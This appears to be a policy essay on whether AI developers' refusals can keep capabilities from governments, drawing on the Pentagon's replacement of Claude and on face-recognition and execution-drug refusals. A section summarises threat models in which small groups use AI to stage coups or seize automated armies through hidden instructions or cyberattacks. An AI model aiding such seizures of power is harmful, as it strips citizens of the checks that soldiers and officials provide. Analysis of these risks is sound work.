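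Private misuse is weak evidence of how capable a model needs to be for weapons research. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers attempts to misuse Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including for surveillance and the development of conventional weapons. Only one of the cases involved the Fable or Mythos models. But those models weren't available early in that period, so the people involved may have used weaker ones because they had no choice.

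Better measurements exist for long software work. On CAISI's program-rewriting test, described earlier, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each passed about half as many test cases as Mythos Preview. A ministry converting a 40-year-old tax system in 2026 with little human supervision would have done far better with the frontier model.

Mythos Preview might still not have done well enough. It passed 80% of the test cases, and a tax system that gets one case in five wrong is not ready for use. Programmers would have to find and fix the faults, so neither model could have done the job unsupervised.

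Converting old software is also a threshold task, since the old program stays the same while models improve. If open-weight models trail by six to eight months on this work, they should match Mythos Preview's April score between October and December 2026. The ministry can wait that long to convert a tax system that has run for 40 years. But waiting doesn't work for a government that wants software agents to outpace a rival's research, because the rival keeps getting better agents too.

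### What can China do from a few months behind?

China is a partial test, because it is a powerful state that Anthropic won't sell to and whose own developers are behind the frontier. The US government thinks China may trail by about half a year, according to Antipov. Yet American officials don't consider China a weak opponent in cyberspace. A person close to the NSA's arrangement with Anthropic justified the use of Mythos partly by saying that adversaries were probably using their own AI systems.

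Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Axios also reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents, so the attackers evidently thought freely available AI was good enough to try against a state that expects to be attacked.

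However, China has had some access to frontier models. Its developers have trained their models on American models' answers, and people selling surveillance tools to the Chinese state have used ChatGPT to write code for them. China also has many skilled hackers who can take over where a model fails. A small country with the same open-weight model but few skilled hackers would probably achieve much less.

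The American government seems to think a lead of a few months is worth protecting. Its June export controls kept Mythos 5 from foreigners but also disrupted work at the NSA. The government lifted the restriction soon afterwards, so the controls are better evidence of what officials feared than of how valuable the lead was.

### Could AI replace the people a ruler depends on?

Every government relies on people who can refuse to obey it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which soldiers, police and spies restrain a ruler. They can refuse particular orders, and if the ruler harms them or their communities, they can overthrow the government or stand aside while others do. AI systems that did their work would weaken both restraints, and might also predict protests and stop them before they grew.

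*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) applies this to coups. A traditional coup needs many conspirators, any of whom may talk or lose their nerve, but a small group with very advanced AI might need hardly anybody else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar argument and adds that if the state already had an automated army, plotters could take control of it through hidden instructions, political influence or a cyberattack instead of building their own. It refers to a fuller treatment by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *Could a Small Group Use AI to Seize Power?*

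No model in 2026 could take the place of an army. Somebody who attempts a coup usually gets one try, so a model used in place of soldiers would have to be reliable. Amodei thought even frontier systems were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and the best models still failed three or four times in ten on a simulated network that nobody was defending.

Officials are easier to replace with AI than soldiers, because their work is mostly reading and writing. For the politically motivated tax audits discussed earlier, a model behind the frontier may be good enough. The ruler also has to replace only the people likely to refuse, perhaps a few hundred prosecutors and tax inspectors.

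### When could a few months' lead be decisive?

A lead of a few months matters more if progress speeds up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers two groups on the same growth curve, one ahead of the other. The leader stays the same multiple ahead if both grow at a steady percentage rate, but the multiple rises if that rate keeps rising, even though the lag in months stays the same.

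A simple formula illustrates this. Let each group's capacity be proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of months it has left before the curve would become vertical. No real process gets that far, but the formula is a fair picture of a period of ever-faster growth. With a follower eight months behind, the leader's advantage is

(m + 8) / m

where m is the leader's remaining time. The leader has 1.3 times the follower's capacity with 24 months left, twice as much with eight months left, and five times as much with two months left. During such a period, the leader could try to make its advantage permanent, for example by taking control of resources nobody has claimed or by shaping the rules that others must follow. If the leading developers all refused to help a government do this, their refusal would achieve far more than the same eight months achieved in 2026.

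Even without such acceleration, a delay can be decisive if the ruler has a deadline. Suppose a president has six months left in office and would need AI to stay there unlawfully. Frontier models have only just become capable enough to help, every leading developer refuses, and the willing supplier is eight months behind. The president's term would end two months before that supplier's model was good enough. A later president could try again, but the legislature would have had time to pass a law or put automated forces under the control of more than one person.

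The delay helps much less if something other than AI is slowing the ruler down. If it takes three years to build enough armed robots to replace an army, a supplier eight months behind has time to catch up before they are all built. A ruler whose soldiers already obey doesn't need to replace them. Refusal is most useful when some of the armed forces or agencies would resist and have better models than the ruler does, because the ruler's attempt then becomes a contest task.

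Such a refusal also leaves the best models in fewer hands. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a plot by a company executive and a few trusted researchers with privileged access to their company's next model. A company's refusal to supply governments does not protect against its own executives, who would be harder to stop the further behind everybody else is.

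## What happened when governments replaced suppliers that refused?

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other frontier developers' models in a little over seven months, and it doesn't seem to have gone without AI in the meantime. The new models were about as good as Claude, so the case is mainly evidence about the difficulty of changing suppliers. In 2020, three technology companies refused to sell face recognition to American police, who could still buy equally accurate software elsewhere. Drug makers had more effect when they refused to supply drugs for executions. They delayed executions in some states for years and led several states to use worse drugs, but they didn't stop executions altogether.

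### How the Pentagon moved off Claude

Claude became the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks through Anthropic's work with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, according to Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Palantir runs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and had built Claude into it. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* describes how Maven passed satellite and drone data to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets. Officials also used it to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

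On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand its work over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to start replacing Claude while using it in a war. On 5 March, the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company a supply chain risk (Fortune, 2026).

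Some defence contractors began replacing Claude within days, according to an investor in such companies, who said most of them were reading the new requirements very strictly, Capital Brief reported. The military was slower. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

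On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put technology from seven companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle joined a few hours later. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still settling their contracts, and that the Pentagon gave no date for when staff would have the models. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

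Claude was still in use when the six months ended on 27 August. On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. On 5 October the department said that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products".

### Was the move finished?

The Defense Department had probably replaced Anthropic for ordinary classified work by early October, about 220 days after Hegseth's order and 39 days after his deadline. The main evidence is the department's own statement, which it also gave to MeriTalk for *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Nobody outside the department appears to have verified it.

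There are two reasons for caution. First, Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", but several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in the last week of that month for research, intelligence and operations against Iran. Sources also described Claude as embedded in Maven. The new models may have become Maven's default while some staff could still choose Claude, or Michael may have exaggerated. Second, the department made its October statement only after the BBC had asked about these accounts.

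The other reason is that Michael's answer to CNBC in November, quoted earlier, was narrower than the statement. He ruled out only war activities, supply chain activities and "those things that they refuse to do", according to Freedom Bunker. That does not rule out the NSA's cyber work with Mythos. "Finished" therefore seems right for the work that other frontier models could take over but doubtful for the rest.

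The Pentagon avoided a gap in service by letting the phase-out, P, stretch from six months to more than seven, which it could do because Anthropic didn't cut it off. A supplier that switched off its service on the day of the deadline could have left the military without a model for over a month during a war, even though rival suppliers' models were just as capable.

### What did the switch cost?

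The Pentagon hasn't published the cost of replacing the models. The chief executive of RunSafe Security, a contractor, called it "substantial", Fine Day Radio reported. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the time the replacement took showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

The switch also lost goodwill among staff. Air Force Times (2026) reported that in March some of the staff who thought the alternatives inferior were putting off the change, and others were preparing to return to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Such delays would have occurred however good the new models were, since staff were objecting before most of them had used the replacements on classified work.

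The Pentagon made up for some of this by approving new suppliers faster, which a government can do even though it can't order a second-tier developer to catch up. Newer AI companies said the military could now bring them onto secret and top-secret networks in less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to a Reuters report carried by Republic World. That saves at least 15 months, nearly twice the eight-month lag that CAISI had measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

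If approval had still taken 18 months, a supplier that began the process in late February 2026 would have been approved in late August 2027, a year after Hegseth's deadline. The Pentagon would have had to keep using Claude for that extra year, do without AI on classified networks, or reach a settlement.

The three-month figure comes from companies that wanted the Pentagon's business and had reason to praise its new speed. It also covers only approval. OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 28 February, and the Pentagon needed until about October to finish moving the work. A realistic estimate for replacing a widely used model is therefore closer to seven months, though some users would get the new one much sooner. It is also unclear what officials left out to save 15 months. If they skipped security checks, some of the resulting problems may not have appeared yet.

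### Were the replacements as good?

No public test compares the models on military work, so the available evidence is the opinions of officials and contractors. Michael said in September that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them", Vincent reported. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so it would have been hard for him to say that it left soldiers worse off. Grok's speed also doesn't show that its answers were accurate. In March an IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question, according to a Reuters report relayed by Circlo.

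The contractor and Michael could both be right, because they spoke six months apart and OpenAI and xAI had released better models in between. If Palantir hadn't updated the Claude model in Maven after the dispute began, Michael's users were comparing a ChatGPT model from the summer with a Claude model from the winter. With a doubling time of four months, the length of tasks that frontier models can complete almost triples in six months.

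One official told Vincent that with a Claude subscription at home, he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He explained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI portal, had no access to his inbox and didn't let him build agents or connect the model to other software. The difference in speed could therefore have little to do with the choice of model, and Claude might have been nearly as slow on the same portal.

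In *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth how the department chose a model for each use and what tests it ran to compare the accuracy of different suppliers' models. She wanted answers by 20 July, but the department doesn't appear to have published any. Its announcement in May measured success by the number of people who had used GenAI.mil, 1.3 million in five months, which doesn't show whether the answers were right.

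### What would have happened with a weaker supplier?

The case can't show how far behind the frontier a replacement supplier could have been, because OpenAI and Google were at or near the frontier and xAI had at least been there in 2025. But the dates of the case allow a rough estimate.

Suppose the Pentagon wanted a replacement as good as the Claude it was using in February, this Claude was brand new, and a new model took three months to install. The phase-out ended up lasting seven months, so by the earlier formula, the acceptable lag was 0 + 7 + 0 − 3, or four months. If the Claude in use was already three months behind the frontier in February, which is plausible on classified networks, the acceptable lag rises to seven months. Leading open-weight models trailed by roughly that much, so the Pentagon might just have been able to replace Claude with the best of them without a gap.

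However, those models were Chinese, and American open-weight models were further behind in the summer of 2026. The Pentagon would also have had to use models with the previous winter's abilities while other countries' militaries could use newer ones. This lag would matter more for cyber operations than for summarising reports.

Reflection and Nvidia come closest in this case to testing a supplier behind the frontier. Michael told CNBC in May that open-source suppliers were "a new effort here at the department". Schneier and Sanders had written in March that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so either their source was wrong or Michael meant something more ambitious. Reflection had still not released a model to the public when Warren wrote in July. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen it and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr., who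 is a partner at a firm that invested in Reflection.

The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight suppliers leading "frontier" companies. But the list includes Oracle, which mainly supplies computing infrastructure, and a start-up with no public model. So an agreement is weak evidence that the Pentagon considered a supplier's model good enough for any particular job. The department did not say which jobs it gave to Reflection's or Nvidia's models or how well they did them, which would have been much better evidence.

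#### Did the Pentagon get the uses that Anthropic refused?

It isn't clear that the Pentagon obtained the terms Anthropic had refused, at least from its largest new supplier, OpenAI. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts don't allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits restrict much the same uses as Anthropic's. The Pentagon, however, describes its agreements as covering all lawful operational use, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for the contracts partly to find out whether the terms differed between companies.

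If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon replaced Claude mainly for work Anthropic had been willing to do. For the two uses Anthropic refused, it would have to turn to xAI, which reportedly accepted every lawful use, or to an open-weight model. The important question is then whether Grok is good enough for those uses, and nobody has reported the Pentagon trying it for them.

### The price of refusing

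Whether other companies join a refusal depends partly on what happened to the first company to refuse. The government had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that one designation was invalid and unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

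The appeals court majority thought it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after it refused the two uses. Federal Times reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) that the majority gave weight to Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down and make military operations fail. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep contractors at risk.

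Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials supported the request a week later, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that fell out of favour. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court doesn't seem to have decided by early December.

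The ruling makes a joint refusal less likely, because companies now know that the government can also cut them off from defence contractors. Insiders told Axios in March that the label would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in contracts, yet investors valued the company at almost $2 trillion when it went public on 19 November. A company that sells mostly to private customers can evidently survive this, but a start-up that depends on defence work might not.

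### Face recognition after 2020

Over four days in June 2020, during the protests about the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies refused to supply face recognition to American police. IBM told Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon banned police from using its product, Rekognition, for a year. Microsoft said it did not sell the technology to US police departments and would not until Congress passed a national law.

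The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, had been testing face recognition software for years, so we can check what the police could still choose from. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2: Identification*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested how well 127 algorithms from 39 developers could find a person in a database of up to 26.6 million photographs. The best algorithms failed in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in NIST's previous test a few years earlier.

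Microsoft was among the leaders, but at least 28 developers had overtaken the best algorithm of late 2013. A police force that lost access to the leading supplier could therefore choose among many others that were less than five years behind. It didn't have to accept any lag, because the most accurate algorithm in NIST's 2019 results came from NEC, a Japanese company that already sold to police.

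Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to NIST, so nobody can say whether its police customers moved to something better or worse. An outside audit, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), found that Rekognition gave the wrong sex for 31% of darker-skinned women in a set of photographs, compared with 1.5% for Microsoft's software. But guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, and Amazon disputed the test.

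The police could still have chosen badly, because the NIST tests also found a wide range of quality. A 2019 NIST report on demographic effects found that many algorithms wrongly matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones when comparing two photographs. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, with the help of software that included components from NEC and a smaller company, Rank One. A more accurate algorithm makes false matches rarer, but it can't prevent officers from treating a possible match as proof.

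Clearview AI, a start-up that had gathered billions of photographs from the internet, gained the most attention among the willing suppliers. It had no NIST result in June 2020, but the algorithm it submitted in 2021 ranked among the most accurate. Police presumably bought Clearview mainly for its photographs, though, since even perfect software can't find a suspect who isn't in the database.

This refusal did little because it covered too few suppliers, and Microsoft wasn't in the business it was refusing. Amazon had said it hoped a year would give Congress time to pass rules, but Congress passed none, and in May 2021 Amazon extended its ban indefinitely.

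### Execution drugs

Drug makers' refusal to supply drugs for executions was much broader, and state governments had to accept worse substitutes. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion for the Supreme Court in *Glossip v. Gross* (2015) describes the early steps.

For lethal injections, most American states used sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic, followed by a drug that paralyses and one that stops the heart. Hospira, the only American maker of thiopental, left the market in January 2011 after Italy, where the company planned to make the drug, objected to its use in executions. Some states had already bought thiopental from a small London wholesaler, but Britain restricted exports in November 2010 and American courts later blocked imports of the unapproved drug.

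The first full replacement for thiopental was pentobarbital, another barbiturate, and it worked well for the states. Oklahoma used it in an execution in December 2010, and all 43 US executions in 2012 used it. So the refusal to supply thiopental delayed many states by months rather than stopping them. But in 2011 Lundbeck, the Danish maker of pentobarbital, began to keep its product from prisons too.

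Texas and several other states then bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order. Texas executed 16 people in 2013 and 13 in 2015, so its supply held up. States that couldn't find such a pharmacy tried midazolam, a sedative that critics said could not reliably keep a prisoner unconscious while the other drugs took effect.

Three executions with midazolam went badly in 2014. In Ohio, Dennis McGuire gasped and took about 25 minutes to die. In Oklahoma, Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after his execution began, though the state's investigation mainly blamed a faulty intravenous line. In Arizona, Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die, and staff gave him 15 doses in that time. The Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's use of midazolam the next year by five votes to four. It ruled that the prisoners had shown neither that the drug carried a substantial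 risk of severe pain nor that the state could get a better one.

| State | Longest pause after the refusals began | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | none of more than a few months until the pandemic | pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies |
| Ohio | January 2014 to July 2017, and again from July 2018 | midazolam, then governor's reprieves |
| Oklahoma | January 2015 to October 2021 | midazolam again |
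| Arizona | July 2014 to May 2022 | pentobarbital |
| South Carolina | May 2011 to September 2024 | pentobarbital, after a secrecy law |

The refusals caused only part of this delay. Oklahoma stopped executions after discovering it had used the wrong heart-stopping drug in one of them, and lawsuits prolonged several pauses. South Carolina is the clearest case of a shortage. It had no executions for 13 years. In May 2023 it passed a law to hide its suppliers' names, and by September it had pentobarbital. This suggests that some suppliers had been willing to sell all along but feared publicity.

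Nationally, executions fell from 52 in 2009 to 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. But the number had already fallen from 98 in 1999, before any maker refused, and juries were handing down fewer death sentences. The pandemic also held down the 2021 figure. Executions then rose to 25 in 2024 and more than 40 in 2025. I suspect refusal prevented or postponed many executions in the 2010s, but it is hard to say how many.

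Some governments stopped looking for the drug and changed the execution method. South Carolina brought in a firing squad, and Alabama began using nitrogen gas in January 2024. A government without a good enough AI model can similarly hire more analysts or use ordinary software, and may find that it needed the model less than it had thought.

Comparing AI with lethal injection drugs overstates how much a refusal by AI developers could achieve. Each execution uses up a dose and doses expire, so a state must keep buying the drugs, and suppliers can refuse each time. A government that downloads an open-weight model needs the supplier only once, so only closed models are much like the drugs.

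On the other hand, a state stuck with midazolam in 2014 still had the same bad drug in 2017, whereas second-tier AI developers improve their models. A ministry using a poor model in 2024 could have had a far better one from the same supplier a year later.

### The foreign availability test

US export law has long had a test for when withholding a product becomes pointless. When the government forbids American companies to export a product for national security reasons, they lose business if foreign buyers can get it elsewhere. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations therefore lets an exporter argue that the product has "foreign availability", meaning that a comparable item is actually available to the buyer's country from a non-American source in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

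Under the regulations, quality depends on an item's function, technological approach, performance thresholds, maintainability, service life and any other factor relevant to the control's purpose. The rival product doesn't have to be the best. In July 1989 the Commerce Department used the test to lift controls on exports of desktop computers in the class of the IBM PC AT to the Soviet bloc, because other countries were making plenty of them. The technology was about five years old, since IBM had introduced the AT in 1984.

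When AI developers refuse, they withhold the product and a government, possibly their own, wants it. The test fits this case well if any source outside the group that refuses counts as "foreign".

| Condition | What it means for a model behind the frontier |
|---|---|
| Actually available | The government can buy it or download it, and its own rules allow its use |
| From another source | No member of the refusing group can withdraw it |
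| Comparable quality | It meets the standard for the refused task |
| Sufficient quantity | The government has the chips and engineers to run it for everyone who needs it |

The leading Chinese open-weight models meet the first condition for many governments, but not for the Pentagon, which won't use them. How much a government can use a model depends on its computing power. An intelligence service that wants Kimi K3 for a few hundred analysts can probably get enough chips, but a government that wants to watch every camera in the country might not.

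The law's mention of service life matters for contest tasks, because a model for breaking into well-defended networks may be comparable when the government installs it and useless within a year. An official applying the test would have to ask whether the supplier will keep delivering better models, as well as whether its present one is good enough.

The law lets the President keep a control on a widely available product if lifting it would harm national security. A developer can likewise refuse to supply a government even if a substitute exists. The availability test shows only whether the refusal will keep the capability from the government.
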